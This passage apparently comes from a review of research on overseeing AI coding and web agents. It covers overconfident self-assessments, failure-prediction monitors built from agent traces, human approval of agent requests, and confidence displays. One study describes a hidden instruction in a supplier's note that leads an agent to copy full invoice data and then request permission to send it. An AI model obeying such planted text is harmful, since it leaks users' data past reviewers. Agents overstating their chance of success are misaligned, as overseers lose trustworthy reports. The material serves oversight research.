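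Coding agents are overconfident too. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had agents estimate their chance of success on 100 programming tasks, and those that estimated 80% succeeded far less often. Estimates were high for both successes and failures, so a threshold on the estimate would have separated the two poorly. Telling the agents to look for faults in the work reduced the rate of overconfident failures from 72% to 45%.

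### Predicting failure halfway through a task

A reviewer who sees only finished work can't stop an agent that is wasting hours or about to do damage. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) try to predict failure from the steps an agent has taken so far.

One way to predict whether an agent's run will fail starts by turning many recorded runs into a map called a finite-state machine. Each state on the map is the agent's latest type of action, such as searching or editing, and the links show which action came next and how often. For SWE-agent, a program that fixes software bugs, the map has only 25 states. A statistical model then learns to predict failure from features such as the time spent in each state, the number of errors and how unusual the steps were.

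The researchers score the predictions with AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5. For SWE-agent, the score was 0.784 with the full run and 0.722 with only the first half. Cho and colleagues point out that the halfway score is 92% of the full one, but if we compare how far each score is above 0.5, the figure is 78%. Operators also couldn't identify the halfway point during a live run, because they wouldn't yet know how long the run would last.

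They also tested a simpler monitor that looks at how often the agent goes round in circles and how many different states it has visited. On average, it gave its alert after 32% of the run. It caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of its alerts were right, but 84.3% of all runs failed anyway. In 1,000 runs, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 805 | 132 |
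| No alert | 38 | 25 |

A flagged run is therefore less than two percentage points more likely to fail than the average run, and a company that stopped every flagged run would also stop 132 of the 157 that would have succeeded. The monitor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.904, lower than the 0.914 it would have scored by flagging every run.

A reviewer might find the map more useful than the alert. It could show, for example, that an agent has moved between searching and editing 14 times, and how many past runs with the same loop failed. The researchers did not build or test such a display.

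### How well people judge agents' requests

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 80 volunteers each approved or refused 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, then ask permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what is in the file.

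Each volunteer used one of four displays. The simplest gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice data.

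| Display | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 91.7% | 45.0% | 16 s |
| Exact details | 90.0% | 56.7% | 23 s |
| Instructions and log | 87.5% | 67.5% | 39 s |
| Combined effect | 85.8% | 75.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement in correct rejection came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance, since its plausible range ran from 20 points better to 4 points worse. The statements were always accurate, but in a separate test, the monitor that would supply them detected 89% of violations.

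Even with the best display, volunteers decided correctly only 81% of the time, below the 90% that Chatrath and colleagues assumed for clinicians. The two tasks are very different, but the result is a reason to measure reviewers' accuracy before relying on it.

Unsafe requests would also be much rarer in most offices. If 1% of 10,000 requests were unsafe, reviewers who judged as these volunteers did would refuse about 76 of the 100 unsafe requests and 1,400 of the 9,900 safe ones. At half a minute each, the reviews would take more than 80 hours. A filter that passed only the riskier requests to reviewers would reduce both the work and the share of refusals that were mistaken, provided it missed few unsafe ones.

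### Confidence marks and less checking

None of Hossain and colleagues' displays included a risk score. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that came closer. Twelve employees of a technology company judged answers from an agent that browses the web. One display showed the usual record of the agent's steps, and the other added a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted. The marks followed the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met got a green tick.

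People judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the marks and 72.9% without them, a difference of two answers out of 48. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the marks and 3.6 without. One participant said that a tick made the agent look 100% confident.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a larger experiment, on advice from language models rather than on agents. Marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at finding errors. Marking the uncertainty of relations stated in the answer led people to open fewer links and do fewer web searches. The pilots choosing diversion airports also checked less when they saw a probability.

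*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests testing whether people's trust is better calibrated when they see reliability figures measured in trials than when they see an agent's own stated confidence. The success rates for each type of audit verdict would suit such a test.

Reviewers may also change with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents approved 27.9% of it at first and 42.4% later, while their requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. They may have become less careful, but the code may also have improved. Planting known errors among sound work, as with the pilots' diversion advice, would help show which happened. It would also measure the reviewers' success rate, which the company could use to set its confidence threshold.
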